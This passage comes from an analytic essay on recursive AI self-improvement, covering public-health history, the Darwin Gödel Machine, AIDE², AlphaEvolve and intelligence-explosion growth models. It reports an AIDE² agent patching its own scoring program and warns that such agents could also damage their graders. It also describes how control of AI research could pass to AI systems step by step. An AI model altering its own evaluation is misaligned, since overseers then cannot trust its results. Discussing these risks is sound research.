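Sanitation affects ability less directly, mainly by preventing disease. In *The role of public health improvements in health advances* (2005), the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller tried to measure how many lives it saved. American cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, so if deaths fell in each city after it treated its water, the cause was probably the water and not a nationwide change. They studied 13 cities from 1900 to 1936 and concluded that clean water accounted for 43 per cent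 of the fall in the overall death rate and 74 per cent of the fall in infant deaths.

The economist Claudia Goldin found a mathematical mistake in these figures. Cutler and Miller had estimated the effect of clean water on the natural logarithm of the death rate, then treated the change in the logarithm as a percentage change. The two are nearly equal only when the change is small. For infants the logarithm fell by 0.46, which means the death rate fell by 37 per cent, since e^−0.46 is about 0.63. Infant deaths fell by 62 per cent over the whole period, so the share due to clean water was 37 ÷ 62, or 59 per cent. The original calculation had divided 46 by 62. Cutler and Miller's *Erratum* corrected the infant figure to 59 per cent and the overall figure to 41 per cent.

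Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, raised a more serious problem. Cities often introduced several health measures within a few years of one another, which makes it hard to tell which of them worked. According to their NBER summary, *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, they used data on 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 to estimate the effects of water treatment, sewage treatment and milk regulation together. Filtering water reduced infant deaths by 11 to 12 per cent, and none of the other measures seemed to have contributed to the fall. That reduction would explain a little under a fifth of the fall in infant deaths that Cutler and Miller measured, though the two studies cover different cities and years.

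The three economists also reran Cutler and Miller's analysis on the original data. According to their research brief for the Cato Institute, 79 of the 410 infant death counts contained copying errors, and correcting them cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant deaths by two-thirds. Using consistent census figures for the cities' populations halved the estimated effect on total deaths. In a later reply, Anderson and colleagues report that Cutler and Miller have acknowledged the copying errors but defend their population figures. The 59 per cent estimate therefore looks much too high, and the effect on total deaths is still in dispute.

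If water treatment did not cause most of the decline, nobody is sure what did. Anderson, Charles and Rees suggest better food and living conditions, but call this an educated guess. The fall in tuberculosis deaths, from 194 per 100,000 Americans in 1900 to 71 in 1930, is similarly hard to explain. A huge public campaign against the disease ran for much of that time, but the NBER summary reports that the early campaign, up to 1917, made no meaningful difference to the decline. Both studies start in 1900, when death rates had already been falling for decades, so they provide little evidence about the sewers that cities built in the nineteenth century. Without a reliable account of why health improved so much, it is harder to draw lessons for other kinds of improvement.

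A lower death rate also doesn't show that the survivors became more capable. Beach, Ferrie and colleagues (2014) looked for evidence of this in *Typhoid Fever, Water Quality, and Human Capital Formation*. Typhoid spreads mainly through dirty water, so they used a city's typhoid death rate around the time of a child's birth to measure how dirty its water was. They then matched people between the 1900 and 1940 censuses. They estimated that eliminating typhoid in early life would have added about a month of schooling and 1 per cent to adult earnings.

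These effects are small, and they might be misleading if cities that cleaned up their water also did other things for children. Beach and colleagues therefore also estimated the effects using typhoid rates in the nearest city upstream, whose sewage made people downstream ill regardless of what their own city did for its children. This method gave effects about nine times as large, but only the effect on schooling was statistically significant, so the true benefit could be trivial or quite large.

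### The rise and fall of test scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large reviews that put the rise at about three IQ points a decade, or 30 points a century. Taken literally, that means the average person a hundred years ago would score 70 today, low enough to raise the question of an intellectual disability. That isn't believable, so much of the rise probably reflects narrower skills that schools and modern life teach and tests reward. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* makes a similar point, that higher scores do not mean younger generations are smarter in practice.

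The rise in IQ scores has since stopped or reversed in several countries. Norway has unusually good data because nearly all young men took the same kind of test for military service. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, describe how scores rose for decades and then began to fall among men born after 1975. They compared brothers born in different years and found both the rise and the fall within families. Some researchers had attributed the fall to genes, suggesting for example that less intelligent parents were having more children, but that would not explain a fall between brothers, who have the same parents. Bratsberg and Rogeberg concluded that both the rise and the fall had environmental causes, but their data could not show which ones.

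The fall may not be entirely real. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review, cites a 2025 study by Nordmo and colleagues that attributes much of the Norwegian trend to changes in how the test works and to people specialising in different skills. Norwegian conscripts got worse at arithmetic and vocabulary in particular, perhaps only because they had calculators and the test used old-fashioned words. The review adds that there may also have been a real decline. In Germany, students' scores on a test of reasoning with figures fell by around 5 points between 2012 and 2022. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that this test measured the same thing throughout. Scores had already fallen significantly by 2018, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

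IQ test scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018, but people's results on different kinds of test became less closely related. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* suggests that people were becoming more specialised. Like an AI model, a population can apparently do better on a test without getting better at everything.

The rise in scores is still important evidence that human ability is not fixed. Genes could not have changed fast enough to produce it, so people with essentially the same brains learned to do much better at tasks designed by psychologists to measure intelligence. But the generation with the highest scores did not raise its children's scores faster, and in Norway and some other countries the children scored lower.

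### Which gains run out

In these studies, iodine and clean water removed deficits, while schooling mostly added knowledge and skills. The rise in test scores probably reflects both. None of the studies shows that these changes raised human potential.

People have made small moves in that direction. In an essay for Cato Unbound, the economist David Friedman points out that parents already choose egg and sperm donors for desirable traits, and that doctors already select embryos. These methods select from natural variation, which is a long way from designing a better brain. Friedman also expects biology to be harder to improve than computers, because evolution has already explored many of the possibilities of carbon-based life. That argument has some force, but evolution selected for survival and reproduction under tight limits on energy and skull size, not for scientific ability.

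Gains from removing a deficit end when the deficit is gone. Beach and colleagues describe an example, typhoid in Pittsburgh. The city took its water from two rivers into which 75 upstream towns dumped their sewage, and typhoid killed about 100 of every 100,000 residents each year. Filtering the water cut the death rate by roughly three-quarters within two years, saving about 75 lives a year per 100,000 people. Further work on the water supply over the next decade or so brought the rate down to about 6, saving about 19 more lives a year. A perfect water supply could have saved only another 6, because the death rate can't fall below zero.

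Knowledge and tools have no such obvious limit. Someone who has learned algebra can then learn calculus, and once one person invents a tool, everyone can use it. Each person has limited time to learn, but people can specialize, so a society can keep learning after its members have reached their limits. This is probably why science kept advancing when average test scores did not.

Removing deficits can also lead to further improvements, since healthier children learn more and some of them grow up to make improvements of their own. If, as the studies suggest, eliminating typhoid adds a month of schooling and a year of schooling adds 1.2 to 5.2 IQ points, the extra month adds roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. Using the larger estimate of nine months, the gain is about 1 to 4 points. Even that is modest for eliminating one of the worst diseases of the time, and it can happen only once. For the process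 to sustain itself, each improvement would have to produce another of at least similar value.

### How well the comparison fits machines

This history gives sceptics of the everyday claim a good deal of support. Companies, governments, schools and voters brought about changes such as iodised salt and waterworks, usually for people who had no part in the decision. Those who benefited did not improve themselves. An individual of human-level ability, working alone on their own mind, achieved very little by comparison.

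The improvements were also slow, even when someone knew what to do. Beach and colleagues recount how William Budd showed in 1840 that typhoid spreads through food and water. Other scientists attacked the idea, and Britain did not pass its Public Health Act until 1875. Ten years later, typhoid rates in England had halved. Pittsburgh's voters approved the money for a filtration plant in 1899, when the science was much better established, but political disputes delayed its completion until 1907. More intelligence might have settled the dispute over Budd's idea sooner, but it would have done less to speed up construction, and its effect on Pittsburgh's politics is hard to judge.

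Against this, people face obstacles that AI developers do not, and some of these matter much more than others.

| | People | AI systems | What the difference affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the design | Nobody knows how to build a better brain, and trying would endanger the person | Developers can change a model's size, structure and training | Whether potential can rise |
| Passing on learning | Children start without what their parents learned | A successor can start from an earlier model's parameters or learn from its output | Mostly speed |
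| Copying | Every new worker has to grow up and go to school | A finished model can run on any number of suitable chips | Mostly speed |
| Generation time | Decades | Often months | Speed |

The difference between people and machines that matters most to whether machines can improve is that developers can change a machine's design. People's health and knowledge have improved, but their potential has stayed roughly fixed. AI developers have repeatedly raised the potential of their models, partly by testing changes on small ones. Similar experiments on children would be monstrous, and each would take twenty years.

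So the fact that people have not redesigned their minds is only weak evidence that AI systems will be unable to improve theirs. People of ordinary intelligence might have made great progress on brains if they'd had a record of every connection, a way to alter those connections and a safe place to test the result. But the human case doesn't show that machines will succeed. Being able to change a design is useful only if some of the available changes improve it and researchers can find them.

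Inherited learning gives AI only a limited advantage over people. Children start without their parents' knowledge, but schools and books pass much of it on. A new AI model often starts from random parameters, so it too has to learn from data everything its predecessor knew. This takes months, and developers need to do it only once per model, whereas teachers have to start again with every child. Developers can also skip some of the work by continuing to train an existing model, or by using its answers as training data for the next one. These methods save time, but having to teach each person separately would affect whether people can keep improving only if learning what is already known came to fill a whole career, and specialisation has so far prevented that.

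Copying works in much the same way. When developers improve a model, every copy of the new version has the improvement, whereas every pupil still has to learn algebra even after a teacher finds a better way to explain it. Copies could supply an enormous amount of research labour, as the earlier calculation showed, but they are no more able than the original. If research keeps getting harder, that extra labour may determine whether progress continues at all, as well as how fast it goes.

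Human and AI improvement differ in generation time. Thirty years pass between one human generation and the next, and an AI company might produce thirty successors in that time. Shorter generations bring a given level of ability much sooner, but they don't raise the limit of a fixed series of improvements. In the earlier example, where each gain is half the previous one, ability levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point whether generations last thirty years or thirty days.

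Human improvement depended on institutions and physical works, and this is the part of the human record that applies best to machines. AI systems rely on companies to pay for their successors, and on people to build the data centres and make the chips. A planning dispute can hold up a data centre, just as one held up Pittsburgh's filters. Such delays slow improvement but don't prevent it, unless each new generation needs so much more construction than the last that construction limits the rate of improvement.

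## What the "self" in self-improvement is

AI models today improve mainly through work that goes on around them. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. The everyday claim that an AI could improve itself depends on the answer, because it requires the thing that improves to be the same thing that does the improving. For example, a coach who makes a runner faster doesn't make the runner any better at coaching.

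Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, separate the two roles. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, consists of a model and a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which gives it instructions, memory and tools. The improver is whatever proposes changes, tests them, chooses which to keep and applies them. One round of improvement then looks like this:

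- version *k* + 1 = improver *k* applied to (version *k*, feedback on version *k*)

The improver is numbered too, because it may also change. If it stays the same from round to round, the agent improves but its ability to produce further improvements may not. Self-improvement is recursive only when it also improves the improver, as in Yampolskiy's definition.

### From the harness to the economy

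AI systems can help change things at six levels. The outer levels leave far more of the work to people.

| Level | What AI systems can change today | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| The harness around a fixed model | Any of its code, including instructions, memory and search strategy | Choose the model, the tests and the budget |
| The model's weights (its adjustable numbers) | The data and practice problems it trains on | Decide when to train and whether to release the result |
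| The training method | Individual calculations and settings | Choose the aims and approve the expensive runs |
| The chips | Parts of the circuit design | Check the design, build the factories and make the chips |
| The laboratory | Most of its code and some of its research | Set goals, raise money and buy compute |
| The whole economy | Small parts of many industries | Nearly everything, from mining to power stations |

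Most of a model's ability is in its weights, but neither people nor AI systems usually edit them directly, because nobody knows what most of the individual numbers do. A model can change its weights only by changing what it trains on. Liu and colleagues describe several such methods. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, then trains on the reasoning that passes a filter. In Absolute Zero, the model also makes up the problems and checks the answers by running code. In both cases, people wrote the training procedure, and the model cannot change it.

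At the level of the laboratory, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its software, a statement Salvaggio cites. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that developers still have to check such code line by line and that people decide which part the AI should improve. Even a company built around self-improvement needs the outermost level. Amazon says that Recursive, which works on self-improving AI, signed a $410 million deal to use Amazon's computers.

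### The Gödel machine

The purest self-improving machine exists only on paper. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It has a formal description of itself, its surroundings and its goal, and it uses this to search for proofs. It makes a rewrite only after proving that:

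- expected utility with the rewrite > expected utility without it

Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, with value measured by the goal the machine's programmers gave it. If the machine doesn't make the rewrite, it can keep looking for a better one, so the proof also has to show that waiting would be worse. If the description is accurate, the machine will never make a change that it should have expected to do harm.

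A Gödel machine is a program that improves itself, and nobody outside has to judge the changes, but it must prove that a change will help before making it. Such proofs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to an AI coding agent. The tool might help, or it might confuse a model whose training did not prepare it for that tool, and no known theory of such models is good enough to prove which. A real Gödel machine might therefore search for a proof indefinitely and never change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody could build a workable version until language models could act as agents, and the later systems it describes dropped the proof requirement.

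### Rewriting the harness

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and it keeps an archive of every working agent it produces. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent reads the records of its test results, suggests a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent takes a set of coding tests. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

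After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had found better ways to view and edit files, and had learned to attempt a task several times and pick the best result. The archive also kept two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent that scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

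Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the improver itself never got better. Gains in that version tapered off quickly. This is some of the best evidence that the "self" can matter, since improved agents seem to have been better at producing further improvements. It helped that the agents were getting better at editing code, which was all the improver had to do.

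The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change during the SWE-bench run, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The run took about two weeks and ended below the best commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have caught up. They then put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both the original harness and the evolved one. It scored 19 per cent in the original, no better than the old model, and 59.5 per cent in the evolved one. The harness made a very large difference, but roughly the last ten points came from a better model, which Anthropic had made in the usual way.

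Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried something closer to the everyday claim, because their agent does AI research. They work at the company Weco AI, and their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on problems such as training a small model to reach a target. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and past grades and proposes a rewrite. The grade is an average over all the problems:

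- *g*(*a*) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ) ÷ *t*

Here *a* is the version of the research agent, *t* is the number of problems, and each *r* is the score of its solution to one problem on data that the agent never sees. Every version gets the same amount of money to spend on each problem, so a version can't raise its grade by using more compute. A rewrite is kept only if it beats the best grade so far.

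In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. The new versions switched between different strategies instead of always refining their highest-scoring solution. They also used much shorter instructions, so the same money could buy more attempts.

The gains carried over to other work. The final version matched or beat the commercial agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting. Improvement seemed to be slowing by then, though not clearly. None of the last 14 proposals succeeded, and the version from round 47 did better than the final one on two of the outside benchmarks. Two more complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

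AIDE² was not improving itself in the strict sense during this run, because Weco's human-built commercial agent ran the outer loop throughout. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test to see whether an improved agent is also a better improver. They put the agent from round 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the commercial agent, giving each three runs of 50 rounds. The evolved agent's final grade averaged 0.780, and the commercial agent's averaged 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 rounds rather than 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) quotes an earlier account by Weco's researchers, who wrote that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

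One of the agent's changes affected a program that scored its work. For one problem, the scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent's final version included a patch that prevented this. The patch was useful, but it shows how hard it can be to say what counts as the "self". An agent that can repair the program that grades it might also be able to damage that program.

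### AlphaEvolve and Google's computers

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that works on the training process and the chips. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests score the results. The best programs become the starting point for further changes. Google has used AlphaEvolve on its data centres and on the training of Gemini itself.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | How Google scored the change | Gain |
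|---|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | A simulation of past workloads, then measurements in use | Recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute |
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | Running time on real chips | 23 per cent faster, cutting total training time by 1 per cent |
| Low-level code for FlashAttention, a common calculation in language models | Running time, with checks that the answers stayed correct | Up to 32.5 per cent faster |
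| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Size and power use, with checks that it still worked | Removed unnecessary bits |

The savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but each has a low limit. If making the multiplication routine 23 per cent faster cut training time by 1 per cent, the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of training time. Even a routine that took no time at all would have saved only about 5 per cent. To keep producing savings, AlphaEvolve needs new things to improve, and it has found some. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (the fast memory that holds data a computer will soon need again), work that had previously taken people months.

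AlphaEvolve comes close to improving itself, because it runs on Gemini and has cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The effect is weak so far, though more and larger savings could strengthen it. Halving the training time would take 69 such savings in succession. In 2025 the developers called the gains moderate and said the feedback took months to reach the next version of Gemini.

People also remain part of the loop. They pick the problem, supply a starting program and write the test. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that this can be most of the work. The experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

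### One system or many?

All of these systems needed people and companies outside the loop, and whether that will always be so is an old dispute. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued about whether a single AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson thought this unlikely. He imagined a company, UberTool, that collected a set of tools for improving one another and kept them to itself. Firms in the rest of the economy also use tools to improve tools, and they can buy the best ones from each other, so Hanson saw little reason to expect UberTool to overtake everyone else.

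His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart deliberately used his team's inventions to help it invent more. They spread around the world, but the laboratory never got ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a mouse helps a researcher edit documents but doesn't improve the brain that does the research. He argued that an AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the most important part of the process.

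By that standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² are more like Engelbart's laboratory than Yudkowsky's seed AI, since both improved the tools around an unchanged model. Their results also give Hanson some support. He expected AI developers to share and trade improvements, whereas Yudkowsky thought what one AI had learned would be hard to transfer to another with a different design. The harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed with Anthropic's model also worked with OpenAI's o3-mini, raising its score from 23 to 33 per cent. AIDE² used an Anthropic model in one loop and a Google model in the other. But harnesses are ordinary code, which is easy to share, while a company can keep its best model's weights secret.

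The engineer Eric Drexler and the philosopher Magnus Vinding also deny that improvement has to happen inside one system. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI as a collection of services, each doing a limited job such as writing code or testing a design. Together they could automate AI research and speed it up enormously, without any of them rewriting itself. Vinding puts more weight on the physical economy. No single person or company could make a modern computer from raw materials, so he sees the economy as a whole as the system that builds better computers. His argument suggests a tighter limit on speed than Drexler's, because progress could go only as fast as a great many industries allow.

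The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in a 2017 essay, objecting to the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow regardless of its situation. Human intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and children who grow up without other people do not develop normal abilities. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his claim that, out of billions of human brains, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

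That record is weaker evidence than the number of brains suggests. Before 1903, billions of people had lived without anyone building a powered aeroplane that could carry a person in controlled flight, but almost none of them had an engine, let alone the results of earlier glider experiments. The record does suggest that one brain can't do the job alone in one lifetime, but software doesn't have to work alone.

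Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He denied that he or other leading proponents thought intelligence could work independently of its environment. He also thought it didn't matter whether the intelligence belonged to an individual. A hundred agents acting together towards a goal affect everyone else in the same way one agent would.

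Chollet had also argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only a small and orderly part of those problems. His example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the probability of another head as:

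- (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 151 ÷ 227, or about two-thirds. The rule soon does well with a coin of any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 per cent. A person is more general still, because they would notice if heads and tails alternated. In this sense, one mind can be much more general than another without being good at every conceivable problem.

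Yudkowsky's most interesting reply is that a single AI system replaced a whole culture's knowledge of the board game Go. Human skill at Go is spread over many players and centuries of recorded games, and a talented person who had to reinvent the game alone would lose to a professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo started from a database of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with none and taught itself, in three days, to play far better than any human.

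Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are fixed and a program can determine who won with very little computation. Most questions in AI research have no such instant score. But Yudkowsky only needed to show that a machine can sometimes acquire the knowledge a culture holds, and he did. Language models have since learned a great deal of written culture. His argument is much weaker for the things Vinding emphasises, such as chip factories, because a model can learn everything about them without having one.

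Salvaggio doubts the judgement of a loop without people. Such a loop needs an automatic signal, such as a test score, to take their place, and it will be only as good as that signal. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl. Blind spots shared by copies of one model would add to the problem. In a 2026 study that Salvaggio describes, AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they often kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

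The comparison with a howling loudspeaker is too strong for AIDE², because it still did better on problems from outside the loop after 99 proposals. But Weco's staff had chosen varied problems and kept the scoring data hidden, so AIDE² relied on human judgement built into the test beforehand. If the "self" has to include whatever decides what counts as better, AIDE² was only part of that self.

### If the improver is a laboratory

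Today it takes roughly a large AI laboratory to make a much better AI model from start to finish, and even a laboratory relies on suppliers. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet is compatible with treating the laboratory as the "self", since a laboratory working towards one goal could count as a single agent. If the laboratory is the "self", the everyday claim becomes easier to defend in some ways and harder in others.

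It becomes easier because the process can start before any AI system reaches human level. A laboratory already has the skills to build a better model, and an AI can speed up that work by doing only part of it. Whether an AI system has the goal of building its successor also matters less, because the company already has that goal. So even if no program can usefully rewrite its own weights, AI progress might still be fast.

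But the argument for an intelligence explosion becomes weaker when the designer is a laboratory. Chalmers's argument depends on each system being a better designer than the one before, and a better model improves only part of a laboratory. Staff still have the same number of working hours, suppliers still need time to deliver chips, and managers still have to agree on what to build. A model that is twice as good at research might make the laboratory only slightly faster, much as a faster multiplication routine barely shortened Gemini's training. A better model speeds up the laboratory more as AI takes over more of the work, so AI's share of the work matters as much as the model's ability.

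Hanson's question about pulling ahead also becomes a more ordinary question about competition between companies. One laboratory would have to improve faster than its rivals could copy it, buy the same chips or hire away its staff. Companies do sometimes keep a lead for years, but they need secrecy or control of something their rivals can't get elsewhere, as well as a good improvement loop.

People also have more control over AI improvement in a laboratory than they would over a program rewriting itself in private. They have to approve the money for a large training run and decide whether to use the result. But a company could hand these decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until AI systems ran the whole cycle even though none of them had ever rewritten itself.

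## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

Suppose a company handed the whole cycle of AI research to its models. Each model would be a better researcher than the last but would have harder problems to solve. The fifth premise of the everyday claim, that gains do not shrink faster than ability grows, depends on whether the models' ability or the difficulty of the research rises faster.

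### Three versions of one question

Chalmers's version, in *The Singularity* (2010), is the proportionality thesis, that design ability always rises at least in proportion to intelligence. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in his argument. It only has to hold for enough generations to reach intelligence far above the human level.

Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between the mathematician Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that the gap in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. A 10 per cent increase in ability might therefore bring an increase of more than 10 per cent at the next step.

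Bostrom's version is a fraction, which the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out as follows:

- rate at which intelligence rises = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design work that goes into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that work it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If the system does the design work itself, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then grows exponentially, though perhaps quite slowly. Bostrom got an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so progress gets easier as the system becomes more intelligent. Intelligence then grows at a rate of *I* ÷ (1/*I*), or *I*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

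In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks how much a mind gains by spending some of its thinking on improving how it thinks, when it can invest the gains in further improvement. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, he had assumed a very high return, with computing speed doubling after every two years of work as the researchers experience them. Once AI systems are the researchers, the first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This is the same growth pattern as Bostrom's *I*² case. The argument, which Yudkowsky no longer endorses, assumes that two years of work is always enough for the next doubling.

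All three versions depend on how much more work each doubling of ability takes than the one before. If it takes exactly twice as much, researchers who are twice as able finish it in the same time, and progress is exponential. If it takes less than twice as much, each doubling comes faster than the last, and if it takes more, each comes more slowly.

### Thorstad's case for slower progress

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improvement would then quickly make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so most versions of the hypothesis assume faster than exponential growth. With the numbers Bostrom chose, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18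 months.

Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough, because rapid growth often stops. For example, a well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

Growth has accelerated before, though. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over roughly a million years, the human population grew faster as it got larger. The trend behind the failed prediction was real and very old, yet it still broke down within a few decades. This seems to be more a reason to doubt that acceleration would last than to doubt that it could start.

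Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Using AIs as researchers would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

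He also points to bottlenecks and physical limits, either of which could slow the process even if ideas stayed easy to find. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

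This last objection depends on the scale used. In chess ratings, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers recognized that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He wanted to use only measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, but we can't judge by intuition whether a modern chess program is twice or a thousand times as good as one from 1990.

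The scale also affects the dispute over recalcitrance. Bostrom defended his assumption with Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. If each doubling takes the same amount of work, each added unit of capacity takes less work than the last, as 1/*I* requires. Thorstad replies that the amount of work per doubling was not constant. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

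That increase weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold over the period, and so did the amount added each year. If intelligence is measured by capacity, the work needed for each unit of intelligence still fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Thorstad's better reply is that intelligence has not kept pace with hardware. If each doubling of capacity adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, recalcitrance rose eighteen-fold, and Bostrom's explosion does not follow. Nobody knows whether intelligence grows in proportion to capacity or to the number of doublings.

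Bostrom's other reasons are weaker. He suggested that a system might improve by absorbing the whole Library of Congress, or that programmers might be a single insight away from superintelligence. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that Bostrom gives no evidence for the single insight. Thorstad is also right that the Turing example is one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and cannot show that returns will stay as high over dozens of generations. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also presumably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

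### Why harder ideas need not mean slower progress

None of this implies that progress would slow down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show why with a small example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers.

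Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months, so progress slows down. Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last. The second takes 3 papers and 1.5 months, and the third takes 4.5 papers and just over a month. Ideas still get harder to find, but the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

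In the example, the number of researchers grows while their intelligence stays the same. Economists' models of self-improvement mostly work this way too. This avoids the dispute over scales for measuring intelligence, because researchers are easy to count.

### The standard model

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

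- d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some researchers do the same work or get in one another's way.

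The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

- growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

If β is zero, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, its percentage gains shrink as efficiency rises. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes the team about 1.4 times as long as the last.

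Now let AI systems do all the research, on a fixed amount of compute, *C*. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour is compute multiplied by efficiency:

- *L* = *C* × *A*

Ord puts this into Jones's equation, which becomes:

- d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* again gives:

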